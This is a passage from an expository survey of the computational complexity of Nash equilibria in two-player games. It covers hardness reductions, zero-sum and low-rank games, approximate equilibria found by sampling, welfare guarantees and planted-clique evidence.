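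| Is there a pure equilibrium? | Polynomial time | One can check every cell of the payoff table |

### Deriving the hard cases

In the satisfiability game, player 1 plays +x₁ in some equilibrium exactly when some satisfying assignment makes x₁ true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is as hard as satisfiability itself, because we can add to any formula a new variable and a clause that contains only that variable. The longer formula has a satisfying assignment that makes the new variable true exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

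For Pareto-optimal and strong equilibria, Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the formula has at least two variables and that ε is below 1. The equilibria from satisfying assignments are Pareto-optimal because they reach the highest total payoff in the game, so no outcome can give one player more without giving the other less. They are also strong, since neither player gains by deviating alone and the two cannot both gain by deviating together. The fallback equilibrium has neither property, because each player gets only ε and both would get n − 1 if they switched to +x₁ together.

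The hardness result for strong equilibria depends on carefully chosen payoffs. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) presents an algorithm that finds a strong equilibrium, or determines that there is none, in smoothed polynomial time, which roughly means that it is fast once a little random noise is added to the payoffs. In the satisfiability game, for example, f earns exactly as much as the true literals do against a satisfying mixture, so a tiny increase in the payoffs of f would destroy every good equilibrium. Strong equilibria are harder to find than arbitrary ones in the worst case but easier under such noise, where researchers believe that finding an arbitrary equilibrium remains hard.

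Gilboa and Zemel certify that a game has more than one equilibrium by writing out two different equilibria in full. A pair of supports is not always enough, because two equilibria can have the same supports. The numbers in the certificate can be kept short even if the game has infinitely many equilibria. The equilibria that a given pair of supports allows form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. If the polytope contains more than one point, it has at least two corners, whose coordinates are fractions of moderate length.

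Counting equilibria is harder still, because counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete and the satisfiability game has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus the fallback. Bilò and Mavronicolas note that the same correspondence makes it hard to decide whether the number of equilibria is odd or even.

### Pure equilibria and zero-sum games

Checking every cell for a pure equilibrium is fast because if each player has n strategies, there are only n² cells. A similar search works for any fixed limit on the size of the supports. If each player may use at most three strategies, for example, there are at most n⁶ pairs of supports, and a linear program can check each pair. The table's question about small supports is hard only because k can grow with the size of the game.

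Zero-sum games are easy for a different reason. Player 1 gets the same payoff v in every equilibrium of such a game, and v is known as the value of the game. A strategy x for player 1 is optimal if it earns at least v against every column, and a strategy y for player 2 is optimal if it concedes at most v against every row:

- For every column j, the sum of x_i·A_ij over all i is at least v.
- For every row i, the sum of A_ij·y_j over all j is at most v.

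*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) restates the classical result that a linear program and its dual yield the players' optimal strategies in a zero-sum game. Any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Each player's optimal strategies form a polytope, and the set of all equilibria is the product of the two polytopes. The algorithm in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (2023) returns the equilibria in this form, as one set of strategies for each player.

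The equilibria of the stag hunt do not combine in this way. Player 1 hunts stag in one equilibrium and player 2 hunts hare in another, but the two choices together are not an equilibrium. In general bimatrix games, one therefore has to find supports that fit each other. In zero-sum games each player's part can be treated separately, and most of the questions in the table become simple:

- **Payoff threshold:** Compute v and compare it with the threshold.
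- **Forbidden strategy:** Add the condition x_i = 0 and check whether an optimal strategy remains.
- **Required strategy:** Find the optimal strategy with the largest x_i and check whether x_i is positive.
- **Large support:** Do the same for every row and take the average of the resulting strategies. The average is still optimal, and it uses every row that any optimal strategy uses. Then do the same for the columns.
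- **Uniqueness:** Compute the largest and smallest value that each probability can take. There is exactly one equilibrium if the two always agree.
- **Pareto-optimal or strong:** Every equilibrium has both properties, because one player can gain only if the other loses.

Counting equilibria is also easy in a zero-sum game. Every weighted average of two equilibria is itself an equilibrium, so the game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

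Linear programming can also handle some games in which welfare varies between equilibria. Suppose the two payoffs in each cell add up to an amount c_j that depends only on the column. If we subtract c_j from player 1's payoffs in column j, the game becomes zero-sum. Player 1 does not choose the column, so this does not change which row is best, and the equilibria stay the same. The welfare of an equilibrium in the original game is the sum of c_j·y_j, which is linear in y, so a linear program can find the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The same method works when the total depends only on the row. Bilò and Fanelli call such games regular. Bilò and Mavronicolas credit them with this result and note that it covers nearly all the questions on their own list.

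### Small supports are hard even in zero-sum games

The main exception is deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player gives positive probability to at most k pure strategies. This limit is not a linear condition, and averaging two strategies doesn't help, because the average uses every pure strategy that either of them uses.

Gilboa and Zemel proved that this question is NP-complete in zero-sum games by a reduction from set cover. That problem gives n elements and r subsets T₁, …, T_r that together contain all of them. The task is to decide whether some k of the subsets together contain every element.

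In the corresponding game, player 1 chooses a subset and player 2 chooses an element. Player 2 pays 1 to player 1 if the subset contains the element, and nothing otherwise. Each player also has one extra strategy, a row for player 1 and a column for player 2. If player 2 chooses the extra column, the payment is 1/k against any subset. If player 1 chooses the extra row, the payment is 1/(2r) against any column, including the extra one.

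For example, let the elements be 1 to 4, let T₁ = {1, 2}, T₂ = {2, 3} and T₃ = {3, 4}, and let k = 2. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Extra column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **T₂** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **T₃** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Extra row** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Here T₁ and T₃ together contain every element. If player 1 plays each with probability 1/2, player 1's average payoff is 1/2 against every column. Player 2 can hold that payoff to at most 1/2 by always playing the extra column. These strategies are therefore optimal, and they use two rows and one column. In general, if k subsets together contain every element, player 1 can play each with probability 1/k and get at least 1/k on average against every column. Player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/k by always playing the extra column, so the game again has an equilibrium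 with small supports.

For the converse, suppose there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k strategies. We need to show that the subsets player 1 uses together contain every element.

If player 1 chooses each of the r subsets with probability 1/r, she earns at least 1/r against any element, because every element is in at least one subset. She earns 1/k against the extra column, which is also at least 1/r because k is at most r. The value of the game is therefore at least 1/r, so player 1's equilibrium strategy must earn at least 1/r against every column.

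Suppose the subsets player 1 uses leave out some element. If player 2 chooses that element, those subsets all give player 1 a payoff of 0 and the extra row gives 1/(2r), so player 1's average payoff is at most 1/(2r). This is below the value of the game, so player 1's strategy is not optimal. The subsets must therefore together contain every element, and there are at most k of them.

In the example, if player 1 uses only T₁, T₂ and the extra row, player 2 can choose element 4 and hold player 1's payoff to at most 1/6, although player 1 could have secured 1/2. With k = 1, the extra column gives player 1 a payoff of 1, but the value of the game is still 1/2, and player 1 needs both T₁ and T₃ to secure it. No equilibrium has supports of size one, just as no single subset contains all four elements.

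Gilboa and Zemel point out that the contrast between large and small supports also holds for any system of linear constraints: it is easy to find a solution with as many positive variables as possible and hard to find one with as few as possible.

### Symmetric and win-lose games

Bilò and Mavronicolas's reduction turns a formula and a gadget into a win-lose game, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. To extend their hardness results to symmetric win-lose games, they use a standard construction that lets each player take either role of the original game and gives both players 0 if they choose the same role. The construction adds only payoffs of 0, so the game remains win-lose.

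The equilibria of the new game combine equilibria of the old one, and a combination can lack a property that its parts have. Earlier work had determined the form of these combinations only for games with only positive payoffs, which excludes win-lose games. Bilò and Mavronicolas replaced this assumption with the weaker one that a player has a winning reply to anything the opponent does.

One gadget gives each player h strategies, arranged in a circle. Player 1 wins if both players choose the same strategy, and player 2 wins by choosing the one after player 1's. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random and each wins with probability 1/h. Increasing h makes the payoffs as low and the supports as large as needed.

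An equilibrium is uniform if each player gives equal probability to every strategy in their support. All equilibria of the satisfiability game are uniform, including the fallback, so the game can't be used to show how hard it is to find a uniform equilibrium. Bilò and Mavronicolas used a gadget that has no uniform equilibrium to prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in symmetric win-lose games. Deciding whether a non-uniform equilibrium exists is also NP-complete in these games.

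An equilibrium is symmetric if both players use the same mixed strategy. Nash proved that every symmetric game has one, so deciding whether one exists is trivial for symmetric games, but Bilò and Mavronicolas showed that it is NP-complete for win-lose games in general. A symmetric game need not have a non-symmetric equilibrium; the stag hunt, for example, has none. The restaurant game has two. It is symmetric if we label the strategies "own favourite" and "the other's favourite", and in both pure equilibria one player chooses "own favourite" and the other chooses "the other's favourite".

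Non-symmetric equilibria can be useful when two players should avoid using the same resource, such as the same website. Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014), in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a symmetric game has a non-symmetric equilibrium is NP-complete, and that counting such equilibria is #P-complete. They reduced from the problem of deciding whether a bimatrix game has more than one equilibrium.

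The standard way of making a game symmetric does not work for this purpose. Player 1 can always take the first role and player 2 the second, so even a game with one equilibrium produces a non-symmetric equilibrium. Mehta and colleagues needed a game in which each player must sometimes take both roles. They started from a symmetric game with three strategies and these payoffs for player 1:

| | First | Second | Third |
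|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Second** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Third** | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the three-strategy game's only equilibrium, both players use the strategies with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and each strategy earns 12/7. The reduction replaces the second strategy with a copy for each row of (A, B) and the third with a copy for each column. It then adds the payoffs of (A, B), scaled down enough that both players still use both groups. In any equilibrium of the new game, player 1's mixture over the rows and player 2's mixture over the columns form an equilibrium of (A, B), and so do player 2's mixture over the rows and player 1's over the columns. If (A, B) has only one equilibrium, these two coincide and the players behave identically. If it has two, the players can use a different one in each pairing, and the resulting equilibrium is non-symmetric.

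Evolutionary stability, a well-known property in symmetric games, makes the problem harder than NP-complete. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of mutants. The strategy must be a best response to itself, and if a mutant does equally well against it, the strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. In the stag hunt, always hunting stag is stable. The mixed equilibrium strategy is not, because hunting stag does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, and against a stag hunter the mixture earns only 11/3 while stag earns 4.

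A proposed strategy is not a short certificate of evolutionary stability, because one must still rule out every mutant. That check alone is coNP-complete, and Avramopoulos showed in *On the computational complexity of evolution* (2015) that it remains so in symmetric games where both players always receive the same payoff. Vincent Conitzer proved in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2018) that deciding whether an evolutionarily stable strategy exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a solution that passes every test?", and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

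### Games of low rank

The rank of a bimatrix game is the rank of the matrix A + B, and it measures how far the game is from zero-sum. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a game of rank 1, the two payoffs in row i and column j add up to a_i·b_j. Adsul and colleagues give the example of a seller who chooses a quality a_i and a buyer who chooses a quantity b_j. The buyer's payment is a transfer between them, and the gains from trade are proportional to a_i·b_j.

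Adsul and colleagues showed how to find one equilibrium of a rank-1 game in polynomial time. If player 1's mixed strategy gives a_i an average of λ, the term a_i·b_j is worth λ·b_j on average to player 2. Replacing a_i·b_j with λ·b_j makes the total payoff in each cell depend only on the column, so the new game is regular and we can solve it by linear programming. The solution is an equilibrium of the original game if player 1's strategy in that solution gives a_i an average of λ.

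We still need to find the right λ. If we set λ to the smallest a_i, the average in the solution is at least λ, and if we set it to the largest, the average is at most λ. The solutions for the values in between form a connected path, so the average must equal λ somewhere along it, and binary search finds such a point.

The search stops at one equilibrium and gives no information about others. In *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012), Bernhard von Stengel constructed rank-1 games with n strategies for each player and 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Following the whole path finds all of them but can take exponential time. Adsul and colleagues left open whether finding a second equilibrium of a rank-1 game is NP-hard, and whether some algorithm can list all the equilibria in time polynomial in the combined length of the game and the list. For general bimatrix games, the existence of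 such an algorithm would imply that P = NP. One could run it on a satisfiability game for as long as it would need to list the fallback alone. If it had not finished by then, the game would have to have a second equilibrium, so the formula would be satisfiable.

At higher ranks, even finding one equilibrium is hard. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) proves this for rank 3 and above, and Adsul and colleagues cite an unpublished claim by Chen and Paparas that it also holds for rank 2. In symmetric games, the algorithm for rank 1 may return an equilibrium that is not symmetric. Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod gave another polynomial-time algorithm for rank 1 that always finds a symmetric equilibrium, but Mehta showed that finding one is PPAD-hard for rank 6 and above.

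*Bilinear Games* (Garg, Jiang and Mehta, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for computing an equilibrium when at least one of the payoff matrices A and B has constant rank. This includes every game in which one player has a fixed number of strategies, since a matrix with d rows has rank at most d.

With a fixed number of rows, one can usually go further and list every equilibrium. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) studies nondegenerate games, in which no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the size of its support. Almost all games meet this condition. If player 1 has d strategies and player 2 has n, the number of equilibria grows at most like n^⌊d/2⌋ for fixed d, and an existing algorithm finds them all in polynomial time. Every question in the table is then easy, because one can check each equilibrium in the list.

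A game with three rows and 50 columns, for instance, has at most 101 equilibria. But if both players have 50 strategies, and each gets 1 when they choose the same one and 0 otherwise, there are 2⁵⁰ − 1 equilibria, or about 10¹⁵. There is one for each nonempty set of strategies, in which both players choose from that set with equal probability.

In *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025) compress the low-rank payoff matrices of large games before listing the equilibria. The reduced game has small payoff matrices, but each player chooses a point from a polytope instead of an ordinary mixed strategy. This polytope can still have many corners, so the method can save a lot of computation in practice but doesn't guarantee a polynomial running time.

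## Does it help to accept a nearly best or an approximate equilibrium?

Finding the best equilibrium of a bimatrix game is NP-hard, so a user might instead accept an exact Nash equilibrium with, say, half of the best possible welfare. Another option is to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can still gain a little by deviating. Only the second option makes the problem easier, and how much easier depends on how small the gains have to be and on what we compare the welfare with.

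### Exact equilibria with less than the best welfare

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return an exact equilibrium with at least a given fraction of the highest equilibrium welfare, however small that fraction is.

The proof uses their satisfiability game, where a satisfying assignment gives a total payoff of 2n − 2 and the fallback gives 2ε. We choose ε so small that 2ε is less than r(2n − 2). If the formula is satisfiable, the fallback is then not good enough, so the algorithm must return an equilibrium that encodes a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the algorithm can only return the fallback. We can therefore use the algorithm's output to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

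With n = 4 and ε = 0.001, the best welfare is 6 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.002 if it is not. On a satisfiable formula, an algorithm that guaranteed 1% of the best welfare would have to find an equilibrium with welfare of at least 0.06, which means one with welfare 6, because no equilibrium has welfare between 0.002 and 6. The argument holds even if the required share shrinks rapidly as the game grows, because a number like 2⁻ⁿ takes only about n digits to write down. It also rules out a fast algorithm that estimates the best welfare to within a constant factor without finding an equilibrium.

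Ratios like these make sense only if no payoff is negative. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed half of the best welfare even in games with negative payoffs, and it returned an equilibrium with welfare 10 when the best was 12. Subtracting 5 from every payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged but lowers their welfare to 0 and 2. Since 0 is less than half of 2, the algorithm would have to return a better equilibrium of the new game. Repeating this would push the algorithm towards the best equilibrium, so its guarantee would be far stronger than one half. The satisfiability game avoids this problem because its lowest payoff is 0 when n is at least 4, and satisfiability remains NP-hard under that restriction.

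Gilboa and Zemel's clique game does not give the same result, because it contains a penalty of −nk², which we would first have to offset by adding nk² to every payoff. A clique would then give each player nk² + 1 + 1/(nk²), but the game would also have an equilibrium in which both players guess vertices at random and get nk² each. In the earlier example with n = 4 and k = 3, these payoffs are about 37.03 and 36, so the worse equilibrium achieves 97% of the best welfare. This share rises as the graph grows. Conitzer and Sandholm's first version had the same problem, with payoffs as low as 2 − n.

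Their result also holds, by the same argument, for the payoff of the worst-off player and for the payoff of player 1.

The limit is slightly different for the size of the supports. The equilibrium from a satisfying assignment uses n strategies per player, and the fallback equilibrium uses one. Satisfiability remains NP-hard if each variable occurs in at most three clauses, and the game then has at most 6n + 1 strategies per player. It is therefore hard to distinguish games where some equilibrium uses about a sixth of all strategies from games where the only equilibrium uses one. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a support substantially larger than 1/N of the largest possible, where N is the number of strategies per player. Every equilibrium meets the 1/N guarantee, because each player must use at least one strategy.

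### What an approximate equilibrium allows

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we divide the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 and both hunters go for the stag with probability 0.9. Each gets 0.8825 on average but could get 0.9 by always hunting stag. These strategies form a 0.0175-equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

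Accepting an approximate equilibrium can make the problem trivial in the satisfiability game. Suppose both players play each of the n literals in a truth assignment with probability 1/n, whether or not the assignment satisfies the formula. Each player gets n − 1, and the best possible deviation, to the strategy for an unsatisfied clause, earns n, so the gain after scaling is at most 1/n. With 100 variables, every assignment therefore gives a 0.01-equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the game. The NP-hardness proof works only if ε shrinks as the game grows.

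Some of the earlier questions have to be restated for ε-equilibria. Shifting a tiny amount of probability barely changes anyone's payoff, so every game has infinitely many ε-equilibria, and some ε-equilibrium always includes any required strategy. Instead of asking whether the equilibrium is unique, Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, ask whether a game has two ε-equilibria that are at least a certain distance apart.

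"Near-best welfare" also becomes ambiguous, because there are now three things to compare with. They can be far apart, as in this game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.95 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.95, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Defecting always earns a player 0.05 more than cooperating. The benchmarks are:

- **The best exact equilibrium.** Both players defect, and the welfare is 0.1.
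- **The best ε-equilibrium.** A player who cooperates with probability p could gain 0.05p by always defecting. If ε is 0.02, each player can cooperate with probability 0.4, and the expected welfare is 0.78.
- **The best outcome.** Both players cooperate, and the welfare is 1.8.

The best ε-equilibrium is at least as good as the best exact one, and the best outcome is at least as good as both. A guarantee relative to the best outcome therefore also holds relative to the other two, but a guarantee relative to the best exact equilibrium may be very weak.

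### Finding approximate equilibria by sampling

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every bimatrix game in which each player has n pure strategies has an ε-equilibrium simple enough to find by exhaustive search. They start from an exact equilibrium (x, y) with payoffs v₁ and v₂, and replace each player's strategy with a random sample from it.

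1. Draw k rows independently according to the probabilities in x, and k columns according to y. The same row or column may come up more than once.
2. Let x′ be the strategy that picks one of the k drawn rows uniformly at random, so that a row drawn three times has probability 3/k. Define y′ in the same way from the columns.
3. Compare what a fixed row i earns against y′ and against y. Its payoff against y′ is an average of k independent draws, and the expected value of that average is its payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2kt²). Setting t = ε/2 gives e^(−kε²/2).
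4. Compare player 1's payoff from (x′, y′) with v₁. Replacing x with x′ changes the payoff by ε/4 or more with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/8), and so does replacing y with y′. The same holds for player 2.
5. Add up the probabilities that something goes wrong for any of the n rows, any of the n columns or either player's payoff. The total is at most 2n·e^(−kε²/2) + 8e^(−kε²/8).

If k is at least 12 ln n/ε², this total is at most 2/n⁵ + 8/n^1.5, which is below 1 for every n ≥ 5 and about 0.00025 for n = 1,000. Some sample must therefore pass all the comparisons.

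Such a sample is an ε-equilibrium. No row gives player 1 more than v₁ against y, so every row gives less than v₁ + ε/2 against y′. Player 1 gets more than v₁ − ε/2 from (x′, y′), so any deviation gains less than ε. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

Sampling requires knowing an exact equilibrium, but the argument proves that a suitable pair of samples exists, so an algorithm can search for one instead. It pairs every list of k rows with every list of k columns and checks each pair for profitable pure deviations. There are at most n^(2k) pairs, and k is proportional to log n/ε², so the search takes quasi-polynomial time for a fixed ε.

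The search can also find good approximate equilibria. The sampling argument works for every exact equilibrium, including the one with the highest welfare, and it keeps each player's payoff within ε/2 of the original. If the algorithm examines all the candidates and keeps the ε-equilibrium with the highest welfare, that welfare is at most ε below that of the best exact equilibrium. Choosing the candidate that is best for the worst-off player or for player 1 works the same way. Forbidden strategies are easy to handle too, because a sample from x never contains a row that x doesn't use.

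In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) instead compare the welfare with that of the best ε-equilibrium, and note that the search adapts to constrained problems in general. If we sample from the best ε-equilibrium with accuracy δ, the same calculation gives a profile whose welfare is within δ of that equilibrium's and in which no player can gain more than ε + δ by deviating.

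All these problems are NP-hard for exact equilibria. If one of them remained NP-hard for some fixed ε, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

### What the sampling bound means in practice

The number of draws grows very slowly with the size of the game, but it starts high. For ε = 0.1, the formula 12 ln n/ε² gives:

| Strategies per player | Draws needed | Largest possible share of strategies used |
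|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,290 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,579 | 1.7% |

A game with a million strategies needs only twice as many draws as one with 1,000. With 1,000 strategies, however, there are more draws than strategies, so the bound doesn't limit the size of the support. It does so only above about 11,200 strategies.

Exhaustive search is infeasible in both cases. For n = 1,000, there are about 10^2750 pairs of samples to check, far more than the roughly 10^602 pairs of supports an exact algorithm would have to try. For n = 1,000,000, the approximate search has fewer candidates than the exact one, but still more than 10^73,000. The result is important because it separates the problem from NP-hard ones and shows that simple approximate equilibria exist, but it does not provide a usable algorithm at this accuracy.

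Much smaller supports are not always possible. Austrin and colleagues cite a result that, for any fixed ε below 1/2, every ε-equilibrium in some games uses a number of strategies at least proportional to log n.

If the players only want to reproduce the payoffs of an equilibrium to within ε, they can use far fewer strategies. Lipton and colleagues showed that 5/ε² draws are enough, or 500 for ε = 0.1, regardless of the size of the game. A player may gain a lot by deviating from the resulting strategies, so the players would need an agreement to stick to them. Lipton and colleagues suggest a treaty that each side can monitor during play.

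The sampling argument also works for any fixed number of players. Its bound on the number of draws grows roughly with the square of the number of players. In *Simple approximate equilibria in large games*, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz reduced the number of strategies each player needs to order log m + log n for m players with n strategies each.

### What polynomial time achieves without a welfare target

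If ε is as large as 1/2, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou gave a method that needs only three steps:

1. Choose any row i.
2. Find player 2's best response j to row i.
3. Find player 1's best response k to column j.

Player 2 then always plays j, and player 1 plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 plays a best response half the time and can gain at most 1 by deviating the other half, so the average gain is at most 1/2. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating when player 1 plays i and can gain at most 1 when player 1 plays k, so player 2's average gain is also at most 1/2.

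Later algorithms reduced the guarantee to 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393. Tsaknakis and Spirakis achieved 0.3393 with an algorithm that adjusts both players' strategies until no small change reduces the larger of their possible gains. It then builds a better pair of strategies from that point. About fifteen years later, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) improved the second stage and reached 1/3 + δ for any constant δ > 0.

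Both guarantees are tight for their algorithms, so going below 1/3 required changing the algorithm, not just improving the analysis. Li and Li (2026) did this in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, using OpenAI Codex to develop the algorithm and the proof. They kept the first stage and changed how the algorithm mixes the resulting strategies. Their algorithm guarantees about 0.3095 + δ for every bimatrix game, in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. It places no condition on welfare.

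For symmetric games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) achieves a guarantee slightly below 1/3. It starts from a construction that also gives a short proof of the older 1/3 guarantee. Given a symmetric game with payoff matrix A, it builds a zero-sum game in which one player chooses two strategies, i and j, and the opponent chooses one strategy, k. The first player receives A_ik − A_kj from the opponent. Linear programming finds the value v of this game and optimal strategies for both players.

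Suppose first that v is at most 1/3. Let x be the opponent's optimal strategy, and let c be the least that x earns against any strategy. Then no strategy earns more than c + v against x. If both players of the original game use x, each gets at least c, so neither can gain more than v by deviating.

Now suppose that v is above 1/3, and let a and b be the distributions of i and j in the first player's optimal strategy. For every k, a earns at least v more against k than k earns against b. Drawing k from a shows that a earns at least v more against itself than against b. Drawing k from b shows that a earns at least v more against b than b earns against itself. Since payoffs are not negative, a earns at least 2v against itself, which is more than 2/3. No strategy can earn more than 1, so if both players use a, neither can gain as much as 1/3 by deviating.

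Jaillet and Farina improve the second case by repeatedly mixing *a* with strategies that reduce the payoffs of the most attractive deviations. At most 13 such steps give a 0.3-equilibrium, and with more steps the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.2929). Both players use the same strategy in the resulting approximate equilibrium.

### Adding a welfare guarantee

An algorithm with any of these guarantees can still return an approximate equilibrium with very low welfare. However, Austrin and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 1/2-equilibrium with welfare at least as high as that of the best exact equilibrium.

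They first show that there is such a 1/2-equilibrium in which one player uses a pure strategy. Let (x, y) be the best exact equilibrium, and suppose player 1's payoff v₁ is at least as high as player 2's payoff v₂. Since v₁ is an average over the columns that y uses, at least one of those columns, j, gives player 1 at least v₁ against x. Every column that y uses is a best response to x, so player 2 still gets v₂ from j. If player 1 can gain at most 1/2 by deviating from (x, j), then (x, j) is the required 1/2-equilibrium.

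Otherwise, let player 1 play x half of the time and a best response to j the other half. As in the simple method, neither player can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. The best response earns player 1 at least 1/2 more than x does, so player 1's payoff rises to at least v₁ + 1/4. This gain also means that v₁ is at most 1/2, and so is v₂. Player 2's payoff may fall, but not below v₂/2, so player 2 loses at most 1/4. The total payoff is therefore still at least v₁ + v₂.

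The algorithm finds such a profile by trying every pure strategy for each player in turn. With one player's pure strategy fixed, the welfare and the limits on deviations are linear in the other player's probabilities, so a linear program can find the best choice. For ε below 1/2, Austrin and colleagues give evidence, based on the planted clique problem, that no polynomial-time algorithm comes arbitrarily close to this benchmark.

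In *Approximate Nash Equilibria with Near Optimal Social Welfare* (2015), Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński compare an equilibrium's welfare with that of the best outcome. They proved that for ε of at least 1/2, every game has an ε-equilibrium with at least 2√ε − ε of the best outcome's welfare. At ε = 1/2, this share is 91.4%. No higher share can be guaranteed for all games, and a polynomial-time algorithm achieves it. This guarantee is better than that of Austrin and colleagues' algorithm when all exact equilibria have low welfare, and slightly worse when the best exact equilibrium is also the best outcome.

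Below 1/2, their guarantee depends on how well we can solve the problem without a welfare target. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε*-equilibrium, for some ε* below ε. We can let each player follow that equilibrium with probability 1 − p and otherwise play their part in the best outcome. Both players follow the equilibrium with probability (1 − p)², and in that case a deviation gains at most ε* on average. In all other cases it gains at most 1. The result is an ε-equilibrium if

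(1 − p)²·ε* + 1 − (1 − p)² = ε,

which gives p = 1 − √((1 − ε)/(1 − ε*)). Both players play their part in the best outcome with probability p², so the welfare is at least p² times that of the best outcome.

An exact equilibrium has ε* = 0, so the formula also shows what share some ε-equilibrium of every game must reach. With Li and Li's algorithm, ε* is about 0.3095. The guaranteed shares are then:

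| ε | Some ε-equilibrium has at least | Polynomial time finds at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.40 | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.45 | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.49 | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The jump at 1/2 comes from a change of method. The mixing argument for smaller ε leaves out any welfare from the approximate equilibrium itself, so the true shares may be much higher. Li and Li's improvement still matters, because the 0.3393 guarantee available in 2015 gave a share of only about 0.2% at ε = 0.4.

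*Approximate Plutocratic and Egalitarian Nash Equilibria* (Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński, 2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 1/2-equilibrium in which the worst-off player gets at least half as much as in the exact equilibrium best for the worst-off player. Another algorithm finds a 1/2-equilibrium in which the better-off player gets at least as much as in any exact equilibrium. For ε between 0.382 and 1/2, the better-off player may lose up to (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) compared with the best exact equilibrium, which is 1/3 at ε = 0.4. The worst-off player may lose up to 1/2, so this guarantees that player something only if some exact equilibrium gives both players more than 1/2.

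## Can near-best approximate equilibria be found in polynomial time?

In a game with N strategies per player, exhaustive search over small samples finds an ε-equilibrium with near-best welfare in quasi-polynomial time, N^(O(log N)), for any fixed ε. When ε is 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm also exists. For smaller ε, there is good evidence that none exists, but all of it depends on conjectures. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026, so the evidence that relied on it needs a new basis.

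### Why the evidence is not NP-hardness

If the problem were NP-hard for some fixed ε, exhaustive search would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time. It would solve 3-SAT for a formula of length n in time 2^(O(log² n)). For n = 1,000,000, log² n is about 400, whereas the exponent in the running time of the fastest known 3-SAT algorithm grows almost in proportion to n.

Researchers have found two ways around this obstacle. Hazan and Krauthgamer, in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, started from a problem that itself seems to take quasi-polynomial time. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium…*, started from 3-SAT but built a game much larger than the formula.

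### The planted clique problem

The planted clique problem is to find a clique hidden in a random graph, given only the finished graph. The graph has n vertices, and each pair is joined by an edge with probability 1/2. Then k of the vertices are chosen at random, and every missing edge between them is added. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or at most about 40 in a graph with a million vertices. A planted clique clearly larger than this is almost certainly the largest in the graph.

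How hard the planted clique is to find depends on k. A planted vertex has about k/2 more neighbours than other vertices do, while the number of neighbours typically varies by about √n/2 by chance. If k is far above √n, the planted vertices can be identified by their number of neighbours alone. A cleverer algorithm by Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov works for k down to the order of √n. In a graph with a million vertices, √n is 1,000.

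For much smaller cliques, the obvious method is to try every set of 3 log₂ n vertices. A set of this size inside the planted clique is enough to identify the rest. This takes quasi-polynomial time, but with a million vertices there are about 10^278 sets to try. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique when k is much smaller than √n. Braverman and colleagues state a stronger version, in which the running time must be n to a power proportional to log n.

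### Hiding the planted clique in a game

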